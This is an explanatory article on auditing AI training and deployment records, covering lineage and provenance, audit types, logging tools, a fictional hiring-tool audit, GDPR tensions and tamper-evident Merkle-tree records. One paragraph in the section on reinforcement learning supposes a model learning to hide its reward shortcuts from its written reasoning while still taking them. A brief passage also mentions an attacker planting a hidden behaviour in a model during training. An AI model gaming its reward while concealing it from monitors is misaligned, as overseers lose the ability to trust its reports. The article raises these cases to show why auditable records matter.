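# Auditing how AI systems were trained and what data they use: records, outside auditors and ethics boards

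## What does it mean to audit an AI system, and what makes one auditable?

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against a stated standard, law or claim. An auditor might check a hiring tool against a rule on discrimination, a medical system against the European Union's AI Act, or a developer against its own statement that it trained a model only on licensed text. Accountants have long audited companies' books, and inspectors have long audited food suppliers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than either.

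The claim about licensed text is hard to check. A modern AI model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so nobody can tell exactly what it was trained on by inspecting the model. An auditor needs records made during training, and those may not exist.

### How a model comes about

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called *weights*. Training means repeatedly showing the network examples and slightly adjusting its weights so that its outputs improve. A large model can have a trillion weights, and they are all that remains in the model when training ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model, and at nearly every stage a different party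 holds part of the data.

The data supply chain starts with collection. The raw text for a language model comes largely from the web. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes four groups that handle data: creators, who write, record or label it; hosts, who store it, often without knowing that it belongs to any dataset; aggregators, who define a collection and may store none of it; and users, who pick collections and train on them. A newspaper article can pass through all four groups without the newspaper knowing.

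Next, the developer filters the collected data to remove duplicates, harmful material and private details. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that changing one rule in the collection software can alter the dataset even when the sources and training code stay the same. Some data also needs labelling, so people, often contractors, follow written instructions to tag examples or rank answers. The labelling firm may hold those instructions and the information about who did the work.

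The next stage is *pretraining*, in which a language model practises predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, some rented from a computing provider. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as radiology images for a medical model. A customer can do this with its own data, which the original developer may never see. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The attempts and scores are generated during the run, so nobody can collect them again if the developer does not keep them.

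In *deployment*, the finished model is used inside a product, and the company running the product holds the users' questions and the system's answers. Some of this data is then used for *retraining*. In hiring software, data from one client's applicants can be used to retrain models that affect other clients, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that vendors disclose whether they do this.

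Training can be more complicated than the outline, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) shows. It describes how the K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built a family of six language models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens, changing the data mix partway through, then trained it on another 1.9 trillion or so carefully chosen tokens in four stages. From that model it trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged the five into one model and fine-tuned it. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, or generated by software. Where another model wrote the text, an auditor tracing the data's origin would also have to examine that model and the data it was trained on.

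The K2 team published the data, logs and code, which is unusual. More commonly, each firm in the supply chain sees little beyond its direct contract partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reviews work by Cobbe and colleagues, who named this limit the "accountability horizon".

### Audit, auditability, traceability, lineage

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the general idea of an audit in ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). An auditor needs criteria, which may come from a law, a contract or a company's own policy, and needs evidence that someone else could verify. The audit is the documented comparison of the two. By this definition a researcher who pokes at a chatbot and reports something odd has done useful work but has not carried out an audit, because there was no stated requirement to compare the behaviour with. (Plenty of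 people use the word more loosely.)

*Auditability* is the set of properties of a system and its records that make such a comparison possible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A company could keep its model secret from the public but show an auditor complete files under a confidentiality agreement, which would make the system auditable without making it transparent to the public. Conversely, if a developer published every weight of a model but kept no notes on its data, anyone could run the model but nobody could audit its training.

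The records have to cover people's decisions as well as data. *Enable AI auditing*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, suggests that an audit log include who modified a system, under what authority and why.

*Traceability* means being able to follow a model, or one of its outputs, back to the data, code and decisions behind it. Sheh and Geappen compare it with food. When a jar is contaminated, the batch number identifies the factory, the factory's files identify the supplier of the bad ingredient, and the supplier can warn every other factory that bought from the same batch. A similar problem arose in AI late in 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that developers had used the dataset for Stable Diffusion and many lesser-known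 image generators, and that nobody could list them all.

An auditor generally cannot trace a model back to its training data without records. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training turns text into numbers, which do not link back to the text by default. Traceability therefore depends on *lineage*, the recorded chain from source data through each processing step to the model. Some writers use a separate term, *provenance*, for origin, ownership and rights, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does. An auditor needs both, so a record that lists web addresses but omits the licences is incomplete.

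A model's training history can also include the training of earlier models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss models made by continuing the training of an earlier pair. The smaller one was trained on roughly 4 trillion new tokens, on top of its predecessor's 15 trillion, and an auditor of the new model has to account for all 19 trillion. The Apertus team makes this feasible by publishing a list of its datasets with versions and licences, along with saved models from the later stages. A developer who did not keep such a record cannot recreate it by repeating the training, because two runs of the same procedure give different weights, owing to how chips schedule and round their arithmetic.

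Even extensive testing of a model cannot replace records of where its training data came from. Suppose two developers train the same kind of model on the same ten thousand novels, but one bought licences and the other downloaded pirated copies. Because the texts are identical, the models can be identical too. An auditor would then have to check receipts and download logs, rather than question the models, to find out which one was trained lawfully.

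Output tests are still useful. The news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, by examining its results. But finding a disparity does not identify its cause, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that outside investigators have mostly had to look for disparities with little view of internal processes and logs.

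### Who audits, and what they examine

ISO sorts audits by who performs them. In an internal (or first-party) audit, an organisation checks itself, or someone does so on its behalf. In a customer (or second-party) audit, a buyer checks its supplier. For example, a city might insist on testing facial recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification firm or a regulator, does the checking.

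Sources disagree about who counts as a third-party auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) applies the term to ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to do the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls anyone hired by the audited organisation an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for those it has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The simplest definition is that a third-party auditor belongs neither to the developer nor to its customer. This leaves open whether the auditor can stay independent while the developer pays its fee, which then has to be investigated.

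Insiders generally have the easiest access to the files but the least credibility. Verma and colleagues observe that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent. Third parties have more credibility, but they can see only what they are allowed to see.

Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes three layers of audits, covering the model, the applications built on it, and the governance of the organisations involved. GPT-5, for example, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is an application that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The filters can block or rewrite what the model produces, so good or bad results for the model alone do not necessarily hold for the product.

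Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing at the level of the whole company. A firm may use a powerful model only in-house, where it can still do harm although there is no public product to test. If someone steals the model's weights, the firm's security has failed, and no test of the model would reveal that. An audit of training doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories, because it concerns a particular model but most of the evidence is in the organisation's files.

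An *ethics board* is an internal body that an organisation sets up to review and advise on the ethics of its systems. It is distinct from the board of directors, which governs the company, and it can usually recommend but not command. Many corporate AI ethics teams arguably act as first-party auditors, according to *Outsider Oversight*. A board may also take up questions for which no agreed standard exists yet. It depends on the same records as any auditor. If a complaint arrives that a hiring model marks down older applicants, the board has to find out whether the cause was the data, the labelling instructions or a late round of fine-tuning. Without lineage records, its members can only guess.

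### Checkpoints, hashes and signatures

Much of the evidence in a training audit consists of files, and an auditor needs to know that each file is the one it is supposed to be. A few tools for checking this come up repeatedly.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The K2 team released 68 of them for its largest model. An auditor can use a series of checkpoints to see when an ability or a fault appeared, and therefore which training data to examine.

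A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents of a file. For example, the widely used hash function SHA-256 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning `d7a8fbb3`. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a hash that looks unrelated, beginning `ef537f25`. Changing one record in a file of a trillion words also changes the file's hash, which is still only 64 characters long. A developer can therefore give an auditor the hash of its training data today and keep the data private. If a dispute arises in two years, whoever then gets the file can compute its hash again and compare the two.

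A *digital signature* shows who vouches for a file, which a hash alone can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from the holder of the secret key and that the file has not changed since it was signed.

### What an auditor has to ask of the record

An audit of training comes down to three questions: is the record complete, is it true, and who may see it?

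Completeness is hard to establish because an auditor can verify every log they are given and still not learn of a training run that has no log. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the core difficulty for the most demanding audits. Gaps in the records don't always mean that a developer is hiding something. Even in the very open release of *K2-Horizon*, two training steps have no logged duration, and one of them, an early round of reinforcement learning for the smallest model, came as a finished checkpoint.

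Hashes and signatures give only limited help in checking whether a record is true. If a developer writes "licensed" beside a pirated dataset and signs the entry, the signature is valid. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a worse case, in which an attacker takes over a training cluster and plants a hidden behaviour in the model. The resulting checkpoint still has valid signatures. An independent party could check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the hashes. With a trained model, the hashes would differ even without tampering, because no two training runs produce identical results.

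Developers have some good reasons to keep parts of the record closed, including protecting trade secrets, users' private data and details that would help someone break a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues favour giving auditors deep access under strict confidentiality, sending the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary. Members of the public then rely on the auditor's word about files they will never read, much as shareholders do with a company's accounts.

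## What has to be recorded, in training and in use?

An auditor needs a list of what belongs in a record to tell whether it is complete. For training, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six claims that the developer would make about each training run. The list was written for engineers deciding whether to let a downloaded model into their company's systems, but auditors need the same facts.

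| Claim | What it contains | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Names of the datasets, their versions or hashes, and the rules for sampling from them | Obtain the same files and see how the developer mixed them |
| Code lineage | Training scripts and configuration, in the exact version that ran | Read what the program did |
| Software environment | Versions of the libraries and of the system image | Check whether an updated library explains a change in behaviour |
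| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices | Repeat the run approximately |
| Computing hardware | Type of chip and versions of its software | Compare the account of the run with the machines the developer had |
| Run details | Start and end times, hashes of the logs and of the output files | Connect the released weights to this run |

The settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples per step. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the order of the examples. An auditor who has the seed can exactly reproduce that order, but not the weights.

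Tan and colleagues attach every claim to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can reuse one model's accurate records for another. They add a parallel list for release, covering the model's identity, its file format, any code packaged with the weights, security scans, a summary of evaluations and the permissions the model needs. The scheme is a proposal and has not yet been tested.

The six training claims leave gaps, mostly concerning people. They don't cover licences, the instructions that labellers followed, the scores in reinforcement learning or who decided that the model was good enough.

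### Sources, labels and rewards

For each source of data, an auditor wants to know where it came from, what licence covered it, and when the developer collected it. The date matters because websites rewrite their terms and publishers withdraw permission, so a licence that covered a download in January may no longer apply to one made in June.

A description of a whole collection can also mislead about its parts. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends stating the size, origin and format of the data separately for each language. Its audit found two cases in which the abstract of a dataset's paper made a claim about the data's origin that did not match the methods section. It also recommends that teams merging existing collections include a table showing which collection supplied which part. Without such a table, a developer who combines two merged collections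 may unknowingly count the same examples twice.

The developer should also record each filtering rule, the date it ran and the number of items it removed, and should keep a sample of the discarded items. A word list meant to catch pornography can also remove sex education and medical advice, and auditors would need the sample to discover this.

For labels, the auditor needs every version of the instructions and some facts about the labellers. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently report how researchers recruited labellers, how expert the labellers were and how much they labelled. They often omit the labellers' training, pay and command of the language, how far they agreed, and how disagreements were settled. If two labellers disagreed on a third of the examples, many of the final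 labels are close to random, and the auditor can't tell this from the label file alone.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has to keep the model's attempts, their scores, and the exact version of the program or instructions that produced each score. A mistake in the scoring can be hard to spot. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. If a developer penalises shortcuts and a configuration error applies the penalty to the written reasoning too, the model could learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone reading the reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might conclude that the training was going well.

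An auditor could find this error only by checking the reward configuration to see which part of the model's output each penalty applied to, and then examining a sample of the model's attempts. Dataset records would not show it, because the data would be correct.

Evaluation results have to be recorded with the checkpoint and test version that produced them. Otherwise, a developer could test one checkpoint, train for another week, and release the later model with the earlier scores. The sign-off records who approved the release and on what date, which results they had seen, and whether anyone objected.

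### Linking the records

A folder of all these files does not establish lineage, because nothing in it shows which labels went into which model. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a family of standards called W3C PROV for expressing such links. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset, a checkpoint or an instruction sheet. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as a filtering job or a training run. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

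Named relations connect the types. If a training run reads a dataset, the run `used` the dataset. The resulting model `wasGeneratedBy` the run, and the run `wasAssociatedWith` the engineer who started it. An auditor can follow these links backwards from a model to its sources, or forwards from a faulty source to every model that depends on it.

PROV's main advantage is that records from different organisations can be combined. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) observe in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that the vast majority of machine learning frameworks save provenance information in proprietary formats, which makes it hard to combine. But PROV specifies only the form of the record, so a valid PROV file can still leave out the labelling instructions.

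### One rejected application

A fictional case shows what the links are good for. Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that scores job applications. It starts from an open-weight base model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Three client companies supply 60,000 old applications, and a filter removes duplicates and incomplete forms, leaving 48,000. A contracting firm's staff mark each one "interview" or "reject", following an instruction sheet. The vendor fine-tunes the base model on the results and releases it as model 1.4. In PROV's terms:

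- Model 1.4 `wasGeneratedBy` training run 14.
- Run 14 `used` the base model, dataset 5 and a training script.
- Dataset 5 `wasGeneratedBy` a labelling job.
- The labelling job `used` the 48,000 applications and two successive versions of the instruction sheet, and `wasAssociatedWith` the contracting firm.
- Version 3 of the instruction sheet `wasAttributedTo` a product manager at the vendor.

In September an accounts clerk with eleven years' experience applies for a job, and an AI screening tool gives her application a score of 0.31. The tool rejects applications that score below 0.50. She complains, and the tool's vendor brings in an auditor.

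The auditor begins with the log entry for the application, which records the model version, 1.4, and the exact text the tool sent to it. She scores the application again, changing one detail at a time. Changing the address barely affects the score, but removing a fourteen-month gap between two jobs raises it to 0.58. She then gives the versions with and without the gap to the base model, which rates them about equally, so the penalty for the gap probably came from the fine-tuning.

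She follows the links from model 1.4 to run 14, dataset 5 and the labelling job. The contractors labelled half of the applications under version 2 of the instruction sheet and half under version 3. Each half contains 3,000 applications with a gap of more than a year. Under version 2, the contractors rejected 1,680 of these, or 56%, close to the 55% they rejected among all other applications. Under version 3, they rejected 2,430, or 81%, but still rejected 55% of the others. Version 3 has a new line: "Reject applicants who have been out of work for over 12 months without explanation." The clerk had not explained that she was out of work because she was looking after her father.

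Lineage records led the auditor to suspect the rule about gaps. Comparing the labels made under the two versions of the instruction sheet strongly supported that suspicion, and she could do this only because the vendor had kept the old sheet and recorded which labels were made under each version. From the final label file alone, she could have seen that labellers rejected many people with gaps, but not whether the cause was a rule, the labellers' own habits or the mix of applicants. To be more certain, the vendor could have the affected applications relabelled without the rule and retrain the model.

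She also cannot trace the chain back past the base model. Its publisher describes the training data as "public web text", so if the base model had been the source of the penalty, she could not have traced it any further.

### What the usual tools capture

Few developers write PROV by hand. Most combine forms that people fill in with programs that log as they run. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2021) proposed the best-known form for data, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known form for models. Two open-source programs are MLflow, which logs training runs, and Data Version Control (DVC), which keeps versions of data alongside code.

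| Tool | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why a dataset exists, what is in it, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it, and suitable uses | Which models used it, and changes since someone filled in the form |
| Model card | Intended use, evaluation conditions and results, known limitations | The particular run behind the weights, and most decisions along the way |
| MLflow | Settings, measurements during training, and output files such as checkpoints | Anything that happened outside the logged script |
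| DVC | A hash for each version of the data, and the command, inputs and outputs of each processing step | Inputs that nobody declared, licences, and reasons |

For the vendor's tool, a datasheet would probably record that contractors had labelled the applications, MLflow would hold the settings of run 14, and DVC would show that the label file had changed. But if the instruction sheet was kept in somebody's email, none of these records would contain its new line about gaps.

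Small manual steps are the easiest to lose. Padovani and colleagues describe how people preparing a dataset apply a series of improvised transformations and cannot later reconstruct the sequence. Their tool, yProv4ML, writes PROV files and logs more than MLflow does, and they plan to have it save every command typed while setting up a project. They also admit that people skip this kind of record-keeping because it takes work to set up, can slow training, and brings benefits only later, if at all.

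Another gap in the records is the conversion of web pages and PDFs to plain text, which can drop tables or scramble formulas before any filter runs. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) cites a review of dataset documentation tools that found that none had a field for this step.

### When the log is out of date

Automatic logging avoids some of these problems, but it depends on people to list what to watch. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, tested how often that list is wrong. A DVC project has a file that declares each step's inputs. DVC reruns only the steps whose declared inputs have changed and reuses the old results for the rest. If a step depends on an undeclared file, DVC can reuse a result that no longer matches the code.

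Researchers replayed the history of 714 public projects, covering 38,083 saved changes, and compared the declared inputs with what the code actually imported or referred to. DVC's rule of rerunning a step only when its declared inputs change avoided 83.4% of the step executions. But in 3.3% of the changes, it would have reused at least one step whose code or configuration had changed. This happened at least once in 218 projects (31%). Among steps that run Python code, 54% did not declare at least one file they depended on.

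Most of the stale results were probably harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared input in 36, but the change had plausibly altered the result in only 14. From this they estimate that about 1.2% of changes left a materially stale result in place. The evaluation steps were the most exposed, which matters to an auditor because those steps produce the evidence that the model works.

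One of the projects was the system that the Assessor's Office of Cook County, Illinois, uses to produce initial values for homes. In January 2024 somebody corrected one line in the evaluation script. The old code capped estimated values at 1 when it should have made 1 the minimum, and the error affected statistics on how uniform and fair the assessments were. The script was missing from the declared inputs, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. Over the 264 changes up to August 2024, the replay found stale reuse in 83. The maintainers then added the scripts to the list, and the replay found none in the next 141. (The replay shows what DVC would have done under its own rules, which is not evidence that the office published wrong figures.)

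Stale reuse can be reduced with little extra work. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla had a program add each step's imported code to its declared inputs, stale reuse fell from 3.3% to 0.4% of changes, and DVC could still skip 81.6% of the executions. Signing the results would not have prevented this, because a stale result can still have a valid signature.

They also tried to rerun a sample of 40 suspect steps from the public files. Only three finished with consistent results, and the output had changed in one of those. Many of the others failed because they needed a data file or software package that the project had never listed. Public projects are not a sample of companies' internal work, and the replay could cover only projects that use DVC, which are probably tidier than average. Even so, very few of these records would have let an outsider repeat the work.

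### Records of a system in use

Once a model is in use, an auditor needs to be able to reconstruct individual decisions. The log should record the exact model version, because a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. It should also record the settings and the *prompt template*, the fixed text into which a product inserts each user's input. In the vendor's tool, the template might read "Rate this applicant's suitability for the role described below", followed by the job description and the résumé. Changing "suitability" to "reliability" could shift thousands of scores even though the model stays the same.

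Many products also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. The log has to identify the version of each document, or keep a copy, because the document may change later. For example, an applicant might be rejected in June because the tool retrieved an old job description that still listed a certificate the employer had stopped requiring in May. Testing the model would not reveal that error.

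AI agents, which are systems that act as well as answer, need a longer record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes following the whole chain from source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry every time one agent hands work to another. The log should include each *tool call*, a request the model makes to another program, with its inputs and result. Recommendation and decision are separate entries because a score of 0.31 is only a recommendation until a recruiter or an automatic threshold turns it into a rejection, and responsibility may depend on which of them did.

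The log should record when people override the system, in either direction, and why. If recruiters are given 4,000 automatic rejections to review and reverse none of them, the tool may be excellent, but it is more likely that the recruiters aren't really reviewing them.

User data added to a training set needs a label identifying the version of that dataset. Suppose the vendor deletes the rule about gaps but retrains on recruiters' decisions from the past year. Recruiters mostly saw applicants whom model 1.4 had passed, so the new data contain few people with gaps, and hardly any whom a recruiter interviewed and hired. Model 1.5 could still mark down people with gaps, even though an auditor would find no rule that does so. To find out why, the auditor would need the link from the new dataset back to model 1.4.

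Few tools keep such links across both training and use. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to apply principles such as fairness and accountability in working systems. They found many mechanisms for detecting, documenting or controlling one part of a system's life, but these rarely connected signals from the running system with its training lineage, the people responsible and the evidence needed for compliance. Many of the studies described designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions.

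### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A log detailed enough to explain the clerk's rejection contains her résumé. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased. But it requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, which is hard to do without records.

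The conflict gets worse when a fault turns up. After the audit, the vendor ought to find everyone whom model 1.4 rejected because of a career gap, but it can't if it deleted rejected candidates' applications promptly, as a careful privacy officer would advise.

The vendor could split the log, keeping the model version, template, score and decision for several years but deleting the résumé text once the period for complaints has passed. An auditor could then still check how many people the tool rejected, but could not rescore an old application. Before deleting the text, the vendor could count results by group, such as men and women or people with and without gaps in employment. These counts would allow a later bias audit, but only for groups chosen before the text was deleted.

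The vendor could also keep a hash of each application. If the clerk has her own copy, an auditor can hash it to confirm that it is the file the tool scored. The hash doesn't make her anonymous, because anyone else with a copy of the file could compute the same hash and find her entry. Replacing names with code numbers has a similar weakness, and the GDPR still treats the data as personal while someone can connect the numbers to people.

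Erasure from training data is messier because removing one application from dataset 5 produces a new file with a new hash, so the vendor has to record the deletion and which models had already trained on the old version. The deleted application may still influence the weights of those models. People can also object to the use of their data where a developer's legal ground is its own "legitimate interests", as it is for many developers when training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the practical difficulty of removing one person's data from a trained model does not entitle the developer to refuse.

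The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law, and some laws require logging. Companies may also have a self-interested reason to delete records. Courts have let opponents in lawsuits demand logs of what models produced, so thorough records could be used as evidence against the company that keeps them.

### How complete are published records?

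Researchers have mostly measured completeness on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models on the site. Only 7.1% have a tag naming their training datasets, and 29.6% have one naming a base model, though some models have no base model to name. In a smaller set of 6,664 models, 93.4% had no licence file, although a publisher can state a licence elsewhere. An earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information about bias and 32% specified a licence.

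Totals like these include vast numbers of experiments that nobody uses. Popular models are documented much more often. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found a model card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, but the cards varied widely in quality and structure. Popular datasets are also more likely to be documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,433 dataset cards, in which 86% of the 100 most-downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

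A study of 100 model cards, cited in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found that the cards usually gave technical details but largely lacked information on safety and on how to interpret the model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found similar gaps in AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components, including its datasets, licences and base model. The researchers used a program to generate one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the required fields, but these cover little more than what is needed to identify the model. Fields on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often empty or had little detail.

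Hardware is one of the six claims in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models as of May 2026 and found that hardware, too, is sparsely disclosed, and that hardware choices vary widely.

*VIDS* (2026), which proposes a standard for medical image datasets, scored four well-known ones against it. They averaged 29% overall and 8% for provenance, which includes who annotated each image, when and with what software. Low scores were to be expected, because the standard's designers chose the test and the datasets were made without it. Still, three of the four had no provenance information for individual annotations. For the fourth, a paper describes the procedure, but the doctors who read the scans are anonymous. This may protect them, but it prevents an auditor from checking whether one reader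 was consistently wrong.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who use them to find out why records are incomplete. Publishers blamed time pressure and technical complexity. The two groups also disagreed about where important details should go, and Ajibode and colleagues conclude that the information is often in the wrong place rather than missing. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The survey is small, and only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part. Those who did were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't, so the share of all publishers and users who trace lineage that far is probably even lower.

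These studies measure what developers publish, which may differ a lot from the records they keep. But for a small fine-tuned model made as a quick side project, the public page is probably the only record.

### Records of the reasons

More complete forms might not solve the problem. Will Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why that material was included. People build datasets through improvised choices and repeated revisions. Documentation written afterwards presents this process as a tidy sequence and hides the points at which the developer could have chosen differently. Orr's example is the software that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use to collect web pages. Outsiders don't know how it selects which pages to fetch first, although research on such software suggests that these choices can favour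 older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions.

The clerk needs the message in which a client complained about staff turnover and the product manager responded by adding a line to the instructions. From it she can learn that there was a choice, who made it and why, and therefore what someone could have objected to. In a datasheet written a month after release, the vendor might state that "trained contractors assessed suitability using written guidelines", which is true but no use to her.

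A developer can meet part of Orr's objection by writing a short note at the time of each decision that records the options, the evidence and any dissent. These notes will not always be candid. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be vague about their data, and an engineer who expects a lawyer to read a note will write it more guardedly. But an auditor can at least compare the date of each note with the version history of the file it concerns. If the note explaining a filter appeared three months after the filter ran, the auditor should treat it as a reconstruction and ask for the messages from the week of the change.

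## How can outsiders know that the record was not altered?

Comparing a note's date with the version history helps only if nobody has edited the history. In Git, the most widely used version-control program, the person saving a change can set its date to anything. After the clerk's complaint, the vendor of the hiring tool could delete the line about career gaps from version 3 of its instruction sheet, give the edited file the original date and hand it to the auditor. No technique can prevent this, because the vendor controls its own computers, but if the vendor keeps a *tamper-evident* record, outsiders can detect the edit afterwards.

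### Four files and one root

Suppose the vendor sets up such a record in May, when it trains model 1.4. The record has four files: the 48,000 applications, versions 2 and 3 of the instruction sheet, and the labels. A program hashes each file, then joins the first two hashes and hashes the result. It does the same with the other two, then joins the two new hashes and hashes them. The last hash is the *root*, and the whole structure is a *Merkle tree*. The table uses made-up hashes of four characters instead of 64.

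| What the program hashes | Hash in May | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | a41f | a41f |
| Instruction sheet, version 2 | 03b8 | 03b8 |
| Instruction sheet, version 3 | e672 | **90b1** |
| Labels | 7c5d | 7c5d |
| a41f and 03b8 joined | c7d0 | c7d0 |
| Hashes of version 3 and the labels joined | 19ee | **d386** |
| The two joint hashes joined (root) | 5b92 | **f04a** |

Editing version 3 changes every hash on the path from that file to the root. Someone who wrote down only the root in May can therefore tell that a file has changed, and someone who kept all seven hashes can tell which one.

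The auditor can also check one file without seeing the others, so she doesn't need to read any applications. The vendor gives her version 3 of the sheet, the hash of the labels (7c5d) and the joint hash of the first two files (c7d0). She hashes the sheet, joins the result with 7c5d and hashes the pair. She then joins that hash with c7d0 and hashes again. If she gets 5b92, the sheet belonged to the May record.

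These proofs stay short as the tree grows. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to training sets, states that a proof for one of *n* items needs log₂ *n* hashes. If each of the 48,000 applications had its own place in the tree, the vendor could show an applicant that her file was in the training data by sending her 16 hashes. Outsiders may be able to guess very short items from their hashes. A label is either "interview" or "reject", so anyone could hash both words and see which one matches, unless the vendor adds a random number to each label before hashing it.

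How much an auditor learns from a mismatch depends on how the designers divided the data. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity on Blockchain* (2026) points out that existing systems often use fixed-size chunks, so they report only the number of the altered chunk. Its proof of concept builds the tree from rows, columns and blocks of weights, so a data scientist can see which part of a table or model changed.

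### Signing and publishing the root

Signing the root does not stop the vendor from cheating, because the vendor holds the key. It could build a new tree from the edited files, sign the new root and destroy the old one.

So somebody else needs a copy of the root in May. The usual solution is an *append-only log*, a public list that people can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. The log's operator, ideally an independent organisation, dates each entry. The log is a Merkle tree that grows with every entry. Anyone who kept an old root can ask for a short proof that the current tree contains everything in the old one. An operator could still show different versions to different people, so independent observers compare the roots they receive.

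The auditor can tell from the May log entry that the instruction sheet existed in this form by then, but not whether the contractors followed it or whether somebody rewrote it the day before the vendor published the root. The vendor could also publish two roots in May, one for the real files and one for a cleaned-up set, and decide later which to reveal. The auditor should therefore look up every entry the vendor signed and ask what each one was for.

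### Signed claims about models

An *attestation* is a signed statement, by a person, program or chip, that a given step ran on given inputs. Three open-source projects, all designed for ordinary software, provide most of what a developer needs to make attestations about models:

- **in-toto** provides a format that ties a claim to the hash of the file it concerns. A company can also use it to specify who must carry out each step, and in what order.
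- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for the systems that build software, and provides a format for recording how a file was built.
- **Sigstore** issues signing certificates and runs a public append-only log called Rekor.

Tan and colleagues, who proposed the six claims about a training run, would write them as in-toto attestations and sign them through Sigstore.

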